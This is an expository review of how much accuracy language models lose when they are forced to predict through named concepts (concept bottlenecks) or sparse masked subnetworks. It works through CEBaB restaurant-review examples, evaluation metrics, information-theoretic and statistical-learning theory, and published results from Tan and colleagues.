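# The accuracy cost of routing language models through named concepts or sparse subnetworks

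## What is traded, and how the cost is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a prediction, such as the next word or a label like "positive review". It computes the prediction with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. Nobody can say what most of them do. Interpretability research tries to find out how such networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it studies models after training, but some of it restricts the model in advance, so that it has to compute each prediction through steps people can follow. A restricted model may predict worse than an unrestricted one. Estimates of how much worse vary, partly because researchers measure both accuracy and interpretability in different ways.

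In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic from structural restrictions. A semantic restriction makes the prediction pass through concepts that people have named beforehand. A structural restriction leaves out most of the network's connections or splits the network into separate modules. According to the survey, a concept model loses accuracy when its list of concepts omits something relevant, and a sparse model loses accuracy as its number of connections falls, though a larger sparse model can recover the loss with a great deal of computing.

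### From text to a vector to a label

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector for "cold" comes to reflect that the cold thing was the soup. A second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the running vector and overwrite nothing. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors h after layer n are

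h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Classifying a whole review requires a single vector for the text, which *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Bo and colleagues, 2023) obtains by pooling the vectors of all the tokens. A linear layer then scores each possible label by multiplying every entry of the vector by a weight and adding up the products, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. Fine-tuning adjusts the transformer and the linear layer together on labelled examples. Without further restrictions, this produces the black-box baseline against which researchers compare everything else. Its vector typically has several hundred unnamed entries. A model that writes text works similarly, but uses the vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation.

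### The two restrictions

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept and through which the prediction must pass. Instead of going from text to vector to label, the model goes from text to vector to concepts to label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form, using image models. One network predicted ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray and then graded the arthritis from those findings alone. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and then its species. Researchers had already built face and animal recognisers this way by 2009, but networks trained to go directly from pixels to answer soon outperformed them. Koh and colleagues say this led to the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and concept-level interpretability.

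The units acquire their named meanings through concept supervision, which means training them to match concept labels. The labels may come from people, from another language model or from a similarity score. In joint training, the network learns concepts and task together by minimising

total loss = label loss + γ × concept loss.

The weight γ sets how much the concept labels count in training relative to the task labels. When γ is zero, the concept labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary one with a narrow middle layer. Tan and colleagues found that their text models were sensitive to γ.

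The second restriction uses a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry switches off the weights whose entry is zero. If the weights are 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.2 and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, the result is 0.8, 0, 0 and 1.2. The pruning ratio, the share of weights removed, is 50% here, and the remaining weights form a subnetwork.

Pruning began around 1990 as a way to get smaller networks that generalise better. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used second derivatives of the training error to estimate how much harm deleting each parameter would do. They removed about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters of a handwritten-digit reader, and after retraining its performance was almost unchanged. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, improved the estimate a few years later. On three small logic problems,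 they matched the accuracy of the original networks with 10% to 38% of the weights. They also pointed out that someone could recover the logical rules behind the data from a network this small, an early argument that sparsity aids understanding.

*Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines named concepts with sparse subnetworks by giving each concept its own mask over the language model's weights. With four concepts, each mask by default removes at least three quarters of the weights.

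### A restaurant review, worked by hand

Both papers led by Tan use CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews with a five-way rating. People have labelled each review as positive, negative or unknown for food, service, ambiance and noise. For example, "The pasta was good and the room is lovely, but we waited forty minutes for a menu" would be labelled positive for food and ambiance, negative for service and unknown for noise.

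Each concept unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. Read a value near 0 as negative, 0.5 as unknown and a value near 1 as positive. Suppose the linear layer starts from one star and adds the following:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Service | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Ambiance | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The total is 1 + 1.80 + 0.20 + 0.56 + 0.15 = 3.71, which rounds to four stars. (The published classifiers compute five such totals, one per rating, and choose the rating with the highest total.) The last column is the explanation for the score, and it shows that most of the rise above one star comes from the food. Tan and colleagues also measure a concept's contribution as its activation times its weight.

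Suppose the model had misread "criminally good" and scored food at 0.1. Food's contribution would drop to 0.20, the total to 2.11 and the rating to two stars. Someone who looks at the four scores can spot the mistake and set food back to 0.9, which returns the rating to four stars. This correction is called an intervention. The black-box baseline can't be corrected this way because none of its several hundred entries stands for food.

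Suppose instead that the review continues, "And the bill was twice what the menu said." There is no unit for price. If the four units represent only the concepts they are named for, the rating stays at 3.71, while the baseline can use the complaint. An incomplete list of concepts therefore limits accuracy. In practice, the food unit's value may fall when a review mentions the bill. This effect, called leakage, improves the prediction but makes the explanation misleading.

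### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. Of the 5,113 CEBaB reviews, 4,026 are labeled "unknown" for noise, so a program that always answers "unknown" is 79% accurate. Macro F1 guards against this by counting rare classes as much as common ones. It is the unweighted average of each class's F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of that label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds). The program that always answers "unknown" gets an F1 of 0.88 on that class and zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is 29%.

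Models that predict text need another measure, because many continuations of a sentence are acceptable. Pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of general text. Perplexity is the exponential of such an average. If a model gives the right token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three positions, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both. Perplexity can also be a rough measure of fluency when a second model scores text that the first one wrote, but the result depends on which model does the scoring.

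### The accuracy cost and its baseline

The accuracy cost is the black-box baseline's score minus the interpretable model's score, in percentage points. On CEBaB, Tan and colleagues report 68.75% accuracy for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 67.27% for the same model with a concept bottleneck, a cost of 1.48 points. The bottleneck model has the higher macro F1, 79.24 against 78.71, so the cost on that metric is −0.53 points. For pretraining loss, the cost is the restricted model's loss minus the baseline's, and there is no fixed rate for converting it into points of accuracy.

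Subtracting the restricted model's accuracy from the unrestricted model's isolates the effect of the restriction only if the rest of the set-up matches, starting with the underlying model. On CEBaB, RoBERTa with a concept bottleneck reaches 70.98%, which is 0.38 points below plain RoBERTa's 71.36%. Comparing it with plain BERT, a weaker relative of RoBERTa, would wrongly suggest that adding concepts raised accuracy by more than two points.

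Comparing scores from different datasets can mislead far more. Tan and colleagues also used film reviews, in a small version with 100 training examples and an enlarged one with about 1,000 more. On the enlarged version, plain RoBERTa scores 99.13% and RoBERTa with a bottleneck 98.45%, so the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 0.68 points. Comparing that 98.45% with plain RoBERTa's 84.1% on the small version would wrongly suggest that the concepts add 14 points. The small version's test set also has only 50 reviews, so each review is worth two points, and the drop measured there (1.77 points, averaged over six runs) amounts to less than one review.

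Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same dataset. BERT with a bottleneck predicts the CEBaB concepts with about 94% accuracy in the first paper by Tan and colleagues and about 83% in their later paper on pruning. This gap of about 11 points between the two set-ups is larger than most of the drops in accuracy that either paper reports.

Compute is the hardest to match, though the problem is mild for classifiers. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, report that training their bottleneck models takes about as long as fine-tuning the baseline, plus up to 1.6 hours to score the concepts on the largest datasets. The mismatch is severe for language models trained with most weights at zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, estimate that these models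 need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models of similar capability. They compare a sparse and a dense model chosen to have the same pretraining loss, so the gap in loss is close to zero and the sparse model's disadvantage appears as extra compute instead.

Koh and colleagues included a control that later work on text often lacks. A bottleneck narrows a layer and also ties its units to concepts, and either change could reduce accuracy. On the bird task, the error rate was 17.3% for a network without the narrow layer, 17.5% for their standard network, which had the narrow layer but no concept labels, and 19.9% for the jointly trained concept model. Narrowing the layer therefore added only 0.2 points of error, and tying its units to concepts added another 2.4.

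### Three quantities that go by the name of interpretability

The other side of the trade is harder to pin down, since papers put at least three different quantities on the interpretability axis.

Tan and colleagues use concept-prediction accuracy, which is how often the bottleneck's units agree with the concept labels. It is easy to compute wherever labels exist. Their baseline has no concept units, so they leave its score blank. Koh and colleagues scored their baseline by training a linear probe to predict the concepts from the standard network's internal vectors. On the bird dataset, the probe got 9% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Agreement with the labels is a limited guarantee, because a unit can match its label on nearly every test review and still pass extra information to the next layer.

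Gao and colleagues measure the size of a circuit, a small subnetwork that carries out one identified behaviour, by counting its connections. One such behaviour is choosing whether a piece of Python code should close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each of 20 such tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that keeps the task loss at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right token) when every other unit is frozen at its average value. They then counted the nonzero weights that connect the units in that set and took the geometric mean over tasks. By this measure, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with equal pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits checking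 that a person could explain what the parts do.

The remaining option is to ask people. Sun and colleagues showed raters a concept together with the texts that most strongly activated its unit, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the two matched. In a separate task, raters chose between the explanations of two models. The 1-to-5 ratings need to be compared with a baseline, because random pairings score about 3. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), an earlier paper on the same design, the concept units averaged 4.03 and a random baseline averaged 3.15. In a larger round of rating, the averages were 3.92 and 3.08.

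People also disagree with one another. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,700 judgements on pairs of explanations from concept models for images, three per pair. All three annotators agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, and there was no majority on 12.1%. There is little reason to expect explanations of text to be easier to judge. Karadag and colleagues also observe that a correct prediction can earn a poor rating when the concepts behind it are generic, spurious or poorly grounded in the image.

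A trade-off curve plots predictive performance against one of these quantities, and a model that ranks well on one may rank poorly on another. BERT with a concept bottleneck predicts concepts well, but the network that turns text into concepts is as dense as before, so there is no reason to think its circuits are smaller. A weight-sparse model has small circuits but no named concepts, so its concept prediction cannot be scored. The curve also depends on the task, even when the quantity is the same. Koh and colleagues plotted task error against concept error and found little trade-off on the x-ray task and some on the bird task.

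## Theory: when concepts or sparsity must cost accuracy

If 100 restaurant reviews have identical labels for food, service, ambiance and noise, a model that receives only those labels gets the same input for each review and must predict the same rating for all of them. If 60 of the reviewers gave five stars and 40 gave four, the model can get at most 60 right, by predicting five stars. If a model that receives the full text gets 75 right, the concept model is 15 percentage points less accurate, and training it for longer can't close that gap.

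Write C for the true concept values, X for the text and Y for the label. For each combination of concept values, a concept-only model can do no better than pick the most common label, so its accuracy has a ceiling:

highest accuracy from C = average over C of the largest P(Y | C).

(Trained bottlenecks sometimes score above it through leakage, since the standard design has no mechanism for keeping other information out of the concept units, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out.)

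The ceiling lowers accuracy only if the text contains information about the rating that the concepts lack. The standard measure of this information is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), the average drop in uncertainty about the rating Y from reading the text X when the concepts C are already known. If it is zero, reading the text can't improve on a prediction made from the concepts.

A value above zero makes a loss possible but not certain. Suppose 65 of the 100 reviews call the prices fair and 35 complain about them. If the first group has 42 five-star and 23 four-star reviews, and the second has 18 and 17, the remarks about price are informative, but five stars is still the best prediction for both groups, and 60 predictions are correct. If the first group instead has 50 five-star and 15 four-star reviews, and the second has 10 and 25, the best prediction for the second group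 changes to four stars, and 75 are correct.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) prove an inequality in *Pando* that also limits how large the loss can be. They were studying how much a tool for inspecting a language model could improve an auditor's predictions of its behaviour. For a label with two values, extra information raises the best possible accuracy by at most √(½ × conditional mutual information). The same bound applies when the concepts are the known information and the text is the extra information. In the 75-right example, the conditional mutual information is 0.112 (using natural logarithms), so the loss is at most 24 points, and the actual loss is 15.

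### Complete and incomplete sets of concepts

A set of concepts is complete when it contains everything in the text that helps predict the label. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) makes completeness a condition for checking a model's interpretability in a manageable number of steps. The concepts must preserve nearly all the information about the label, and the rest of the input must add nothing once the concepts are known. When both requirements hold exactly, the highest accuracy possible from the concepts equals the highest possible from the text.

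Real sets fall somewhere short of this, and *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a score for how far. In the normalised form that later work uses, it is

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy from the full representation − chance).

For the 100 reviews, with chance at 50%, the score is (60 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 0.4. Adding price as a fifth concept would raise the score to 1.

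*CEBaB* (2022), the paper behind the restaurant dataset, reports completeness above 0.9 for food, service, ambiance and noise in every model it tested. These scores don't rule out an accuracy cost, because they were computed from directions in each model's internal vectors, not from the human labels. A review's position along the "food" direction is a continuous number, so it can leak information that the label doesn't contain. The ceiling depends on a different version of the score, which measures how well the concepts predict the dataset's own labels, without using any model's predictions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes this version.

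The number of concepts is a poor guide to completeness. The 2019 paper gives a case where knowing all but one of the relevant concepts leaves accuracy at 50%, no better than chance. This happens, for instance, when the label depends on whether an odd number of the concepts is present. More often, a few concepts account for most of the accuracy. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a method that finds its own concepts for image classifiers, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the model's full accuracy on three datasets, and a few more gave 98%.

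Artificial data allow a cleaner test, because researchers can set how informative the concepts are. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) did this with images of shapes. The concepts carried no information about the class at the lowest setting, and every model's accuracy rose as the concepts became more informative.

A model with a complete set of concepts can still lose accuracy, because it must first predict those concepts from the input. In their bird experiment, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute values, decided by majority vote, so the true attributes identify the species as long as no two species share all of them. In that case, a classifier given the true attributes could reach close to 100% accuracy. Missing concepts therefore can't explain the jointly trained model's 2.4 points of extra error, or the 6.5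 points when the final classifier was trained on true attributes and then given predicted ones.

### Approximation error and estimation error

The arguments so far cover only how a restriction can hurt accuracy. It can also help, because a model with fewer options has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) explains how the two effects combine. It assumes that some models in a class are marked as interpretable, without defining interpretability, and compares learning from the whole class with learning from the marked subset.

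The error of a trained model then has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a model from a finite sample of data. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, since every model in the subset was already available, but it can lower the estimation error. The accuracy cost is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error.

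The 100 reviews show how the sign can change. The concept-only model has an approximation error of 40%, and the full-text model has one of 25%. The estimation errors below are invented.

| | Concepts only | Full text | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 40 + 1 = 41% | 25 + 20 = 45% | −4 points |
| Many examples | 40 + 0 = 40% | 25 + 2 = 27% | 13 points |

With few examples, the concept model is more accurate because it only has to learn that five stars is the more common rating, while the full-text model has to learn which of thousands of words matter.

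For two-valued labels, Dziugaite and colleagues cite a standard bound on the estimation error, proportional to √(capacity / number of examples), where capacity measures how many different labelings the class can produce. Halving the bound takes four times the data. They also describe an exception that favours the larger class: if its best model makes almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity / examples, without the square root. Ignoring constants, a small class with a capacity / examples ratio of 0.01 has a bound of 0.1, while a class with four times the capacity but a near-perfect best model has a bound of 0.04, so restricting the model to the small class makes both kinds of error worse.

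Their assumptions only partly fit fine-tuned language models. The capacity bound applies to binary labels, but CEBaB has five ratings. The analysis also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest training error, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and stops at one of many good solutions. The interpretable subset must also not depend on the training examples, and joint training breaks this condition if "interpretable" means that the units match the concept labels of those same examples. Finally, a bound based on counting weights would be uninformative, because BERT has over a hundred million weights and CEBaB has a few thousand labelled reviews, which would put the bound on error above 100%.

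The claim about approximation error is more robust because it requires only that the restricted models be a subset of the unrestricted ones. Masked networks meet this condition exactly, since the original network could also set those weights to zero. Koh and colleagues' concept models also meet it when compared with their narrow control network. Text studies often lack that control, so the claim holds only roughly for them.

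Koh and colleagues worked out one case in which concepts reduce estimation error. They assumed that the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and that the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. Among other things, this makes the concept set complete. As the number of examples grows, the concept model's excess error, relative to that of ordinary regression, is at most

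((k/d) × label noise + concept noise) / (label noise + concept noise),

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input entries and noise means variance. With 4 concepts, 400 inputs and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the ratings, the ratio is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the ratings, it is about 0.5.

Their x-ray data behaved much like this. Radiologists grade arthritis from the same findings that served as concepts, so the concept set was nearly complete. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. Another version, which learned the concepts first and then the grade, matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data.

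The concept models also had extra labels to learn from, which could explain some of this improvement. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict the concepts as a side task, with no bottleneck. Its x-ray error was 0.425, so about two thirds of the improvement appeared without the bottleneck. On birds, the side task lowered the error rate by 1.3 points, but the bottleneck raised it, so routing the prediction through the concepts more than cancelled the benefit of the extra labels.

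Other theoretical work leaves open whether tighter bottlenecks generalise better. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, found that a bottleneck drastically changes the generalisation error of a three-layer linear network, while predicting concepts as a side task does not. A follow-up, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), proved that a partial bottleneck generalises better than a full one. Linear networks are very different from transformers, but the result is a reason not to assume that more restriction always means less overfitting.

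### When a simple model is among the accurate ones

A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only if none of the accurate models is interpretable, according to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024). In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr ask when a model that is both accurate and interpretable is likely to exist. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best. They argue that if this set makes up a large share of all possible models, it probably contains some simple ones.

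One theorem by Semenova and colleagues concerns a finite class of simple models inside a finite class of complex ones. If at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, then with high probability the lowest training error among the simple models exceeds the best complex model's true error by at most γ plus a sampling margin. The theorem assumes much of what one wants to know, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption because it concerns errors on unseen data.

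They calculate how likely the assumption is to hold if the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. With 100,000 complex models of which 1% are good, 526 random draws are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 draws. The shares they estimated among decision trees on 38 tabular datasets were far smaller, with even the large values around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that share, a random class would need more than 10³⁹ members to be likely to include a good model.

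A second theorem drops the random sampling and instead requires that every good complex model have a simple model close to it, and that small changes to a model change its loss only slightly. Concept bottlenecks fail the first requirement when the concepts omit something that all the accurate models use. If those models all use remarks about price, for example, no model limited to food, service, ambiance and noise is close to them. The requirement is more plausible for masks, at least when they remove few weights, because setting a few unimportant weights to zero barely changes the function a network computes.

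On tabular datasets with a large Rashomon set, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, reached training results within about 5% of one another. Semenova and colleagues suggest that when very different methods perform alike on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. But their datasets had only 3 to 784 features, and they caution that decision trees may be a poor proxy on other kinds of data, such as images. Text has the same problem, since its useful features are seldom single columns.

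A later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), explains why simple models do so well on tabular data. Random errors in the labels widen the gap between training and test performance, so a careful analyst switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class are good. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees rose on average. They conclude that people are wrong to expect black-box models to be more accurate in fields with noisy data, such as criminal justice. Star ratings are noisy too, since two diners with the same opinion of a meal may give it four and five stars. But the paper's proofs and experiments cover trees and linear models, not fine-tuned networks.

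### Predictions for the experiments

If missing concepts cause the accuracy loss, adding them should reduce it, provided the dataset and the underlying model stay the same. Adding redundant concepts should have little effect. Comparisons between datasets are a weaker test because label noise also shrinks the loss. With two labels, randomly flipping a share ρ of them multiplies the gap between the two accuracy ceilings by 1 − 2ρ, so 10% noise reduces a 15-point gap to 12 points. A small loss may therefore mean that the concepts are nearly complete, or only that the labels are too noisy to predict well.

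The cost should also be lower, and sometimes negative, where estimation error is high. This happens with small training sets and weak models, especially models that start from random weights and have to learn the language along with the task. An LSTM, an older type of text network, did gain from concepts. A pretrained transformer has less to learn from the task's own examples, so restricting it removes less estimation error. As the training set grows, the cost should rise towards the accuracy lost because of missing concepts. There is a hint of this in Koh and colleagues' bird data, where the joint concept model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when trained on few photographs and less accurate when trained on all of them.

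For masks, the theory concerns how accuracy changes with the pruning ratio. A masked network still receives the whole text, so a list of concepts doesn't limit its accuracy, but it has fewer weights to process that text. Every network with at most 100 nonzero weights is also in the class with at most 200, so lowering the limit can't reduce the approximation error, though it may reduce the estimation error. Accuracy could therefore hold steady or even improve at low pruning ratios, then drop at higher ones. The ratio at which the drop begins depends on the network and the task, and none of these theorems gives a figure for it.

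## Classifiers with human-labelled concepts

Text datasets with human concept labels are scarce because someone must judge every concept in every text. Tan and colleagues used the CEBaB restaurant reviews and a small set of film reviews that they labelled themselves for the first benchmark of concept bottlenecks in pretrained language models. Their results measure how much accuracy is lost, which the theory does not settle, but many of the differences are small for the size of the test sets.

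### The restaurant and film reviews

CEBaB began with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews, changing one concept at a time and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the description of a rude waiter. Five workers then labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts for the four concepts, and five gave it a star rating. A label counts if at least three of the five agree.

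According to *CEBaB*, rewriting a review to be positive instead of negative about the food adds 1.84 stars to its rating on average. The same change adds 0.98 stars for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise.

All versions of a review belong to the same split, so no test text is a rewrite of a training text. The standard training set contains one version of each review (1,755 texts), while the development set (1,673 texts) and the test set (1,685) keep every version. Most test texts therefore differ from other versions of the same review mainly in one of the four named concepts, which suits a model that uses only those concepts. Ordinary reviews also differ in price, location and many other ways, so the accuracy loss on them could be larger. The test labels are cleaner than the training labels, because all versions of a review went into the training set if raters reached no majority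 on at least one of them.

The film dataset, which later work calls IMDB-C, has 100 training, 50 development and 50 test reviews. Two master's students labelled each review for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and a third person settled their disagreements. The task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Tan and colleagues kept the training set this small to imitate a project with few concept labels.

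### Three ways to train the bottleneck

Tan and colleagues compared three training strategies from the earlier work on images. In independent training, the transformer learns to predict the concept labels, and the final linear layer separately learns to predict the rating from the true concept labels. At test time, the linear layer receives predicted concepts, which it was not trained on. Sequential training also trains the transformer on the concept labels first, but then trains the linear layer on the predicted concepts, so the layer can adjust to their errors. Joint training updates the transformer and the linear layer together. Tan and colleagues tried five values of the concept weight γ between 0.1 and 1, and 0.5 worked best.

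Joint training gave higher task scores than the other two strategies, though generally lower ones than the black-box baseline. Tan and colleagues attribute its advantage over the other strategies to the fact that they freeze the transformer once it has learned the concepts, so the ratings never influence how it represents the text. Joint training lets a large pretrained network fit the concept labels and the ratings together. It also predicted the concepts better, which is more surprising, since the other strategies train the transformer only on concepts. The ratings may act as useful extra labels because they tend to correlate with concepts such as food quality.

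Tan and colleagues overstate the contrast with image models, for which they say the three strategies perform alike. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, independent training lost more than twice as much accuracy as joint training. The advantage of joint training may also come partly from leakage, because the task loss trains the food unit to carry any information that helps predict the rating.

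### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and an LSTM, and averaged six runs of each. All the bottleneck models below use joint training.

| Model | CEBaB, baseline | CEBaB, bottleneck | Cost | IMDB-C, baseline | IMDB-C, bottleneck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40.57 | 56.47 | −15.90 | 68.25 | 68.50 | −0.25 |
| GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | 2.65 | 71.67 | 70.05 | 1.62 |
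| BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | 1.48 | 80.50 | 77.42 | 3.08 |
| RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | 0.38 | 84.10 | 82.33 | 1.77 |

The three transformers tested on CEBaB lose less accuracy the better they predict concepts. GPT-2 gets 92.1% of the concepts right, BERT 93.7% and RoBERTa 96.1%. These small differences compound because each review has four concepts. If the errors were independent, GPT-2 would get all four right on 72% of reviews, BERT on 77% and RoBERTa on 85%. This pattern is consistent with mispredicted concepts causing much of the loss, though three models are too few to establish it.

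The LSTM gained almost 16 points from the bottleneck. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't necessary, and Tan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, repeat the point in 2025. (The results table in that abstract puts several film scores in the CEBaB columns, so the 2023 paper is the safer source for figures.)

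The theory predicts that a weak model can benefit from concepts, but the LSTM's accuracy of 40.57% without them is suspiciously low. *CEBaB* reports a macro F1 of 0.60 for an LSTM trained on the same 1,755 reviews without concepts, though with different word vectors and an attention layer. Unless the ratings are very unevenly distributed, that implies an accuracy not far from 60%, which is above the bottleneck LSTM's 56.47%. The gain from adding concepts may therefore reflect a badly trained baseline. On the film reviews, the LSTM gained only a quarter of a point.

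### Why macro F1 is higher than accuracy

Tan and colleagues report macro F1 scores on CEBaB that are 9 to 14 points above accuracy for every transformer and 20 points above it for the plain LSTM. Macro F1 can exceed accuracy when a model does best on the rare labels, but a gap this wide is unusual. The CEBaB team's BERT and RoBERTa classifiers both had a macro F1 of 70, which is close to the accuracies that Tan and colleagues report but far below the F1 scores of about 79 and 80 that they report.

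The likely reason is a different way of averaging. Suppose the scoring code turns the five-way task into five yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a four-star review?", and averages the F1 of the "yes" and "no" answers. The "no" answers are easy, since most reviews don't have four stars, and they pull the average up. If the five ratings are equally common and the error rate is e, the F1 is about 1 − e for "yes" and 1 − e/4 for "no", so

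average F1 = 1 − 0.625 × e.

For the plain models, this formula gives 62.9 for the LSTM, 79.2 for GPT-2, 80.5 for BERT and 82.1 for RoBERTa. The published scores are each about two points lower, at 60.7, 77.3, 78.7 and 80.2. Unequal numbers of reviews per rating could explain the difference.

A later paper, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), provides a cleaner check of the formula. It reports the same kind of gap on CEBaB and also tests on AG News, a set of news stories with four equally common topics. With four such classes, the formula becomes 1 − ⅔ × e. The paper's BERT classifier is 93.4% accurate, which implies an F1 of 95.6, the published figure. For the four other models on AG News, the formula gives the published F1 to within 0.1 points. With two equally common classes, the formula reduces to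 plain accuracy, and the paper's accuracy and F1 scores are identical on its two-way film task.

None of this is confirmed by the scoring code, but the fit is close enough to treat the CEBaB F1 scores mostly as rescaled accuracy. BERT's slightly higher F1 with a bottleneck is therefore only weak evidence that the bottleneck helps with rare ratings.

### Adding concept labels from ChatGPT

Tan and colleagues also tried to use fewer human labels. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) for more concepts and kept six for restaurants: cleanliness, price, location, menu variety, waiting time and waiting area. They added 3,000 Yelp reviews, 2,000 of them for training, and had ChatGPT supply the missing concept labels. Each prompt contained three human-labelled examples, one positive, one negative and one unknown, followed by the new review. They expanded the film data in the same way, from four concepts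 to eight and from 100 training reviews to 1,100.

On reviews that people had already labelled, ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 69% to 79% of the time for the restaurant concepts and 61% to 73% for the film concepts. Its agreement on the noise concept was 77.7%, slightly below the 79% it would have reached by always answering "unknown".

The next table shows accuracy on the enlarged data. The baseline trains on the extra reviews too, but only on their task labels.

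| Model | CEBaB, baseline | Bottleneck | Bottleneck + MixUp | IMDB-C, baseline | Bottleneck | Bottleneck + MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 43.34 | 54.54 | 59.67 | 90.50 | 93.02 | 94.35 |
| GPT-2 | 67.26 | 63.57 | 65.54 | 97.64 | 96.85 | 97.89 |
| BERT | 71.81 | 68.23 | 70.58 | 98.89 | 97.62 | 98.18 |
| RoBERTa | 73.12 | 69.85 | 72.88 | 99.13 | 98.45 | 99.69 |

On the restaurant data, RoBERTa's accuracy loss rose from 0.38 to 3.27 points because the baseline improved and the bottleneck model got worse. BERT's loss rose to 3.58 points and GPT-2's to 3.69. RoBERTa's concept accuracy also fell, from 96.1% to 91.5%. Tan and colleagues conclude that CEBaB already had enough human labels, and that the noisy ones made the model worse. This is plausible, but the number of concepts and the source of the reviews changed at the same time. For the same reason, the result doesn't refute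 the prediction that adding a missing concept such as price should reduce the loss.

Concept-level MixUp is their remedy for the noise. It trains the model on blends of two reviews:

1. Take a review from the human-labelled or the ChatGPT-labelled set, and draw a partner at random from both sets combined.
2. Draw a number λ between 0 and 1 from a symmetric beta distribution. If it is below 0.5, replace it with 1 − λ, so that the original review always supplies at least half of the blend.
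3. Run both texts through the transformer and average the two resulting vectors, with weight λ on the original review and 1 − λ on its partner.
4. Average the concept labels and the task labels in the same proportions.
5. Compute the joint loss on the blends. Add the loss for the human-labelled set to τ times the loss for the ChatGPT-labelled set. The best value of τ was 1, which gives the two losses equal weight.

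Suppose λ is 0.8, the original review has positive food (1) and four stars, and its partner has negative food (0) and two stars. The blended vector then has a food target of 0.8 and a rating target of 80% four stars and 20% two stars. If ChatGPT got the partner's food label wrong, the blended target should have been 1, so it is off by 0.2, compared with 1 in ordinary training. This smaller error makes the model less likely to memorise individual mistakes.

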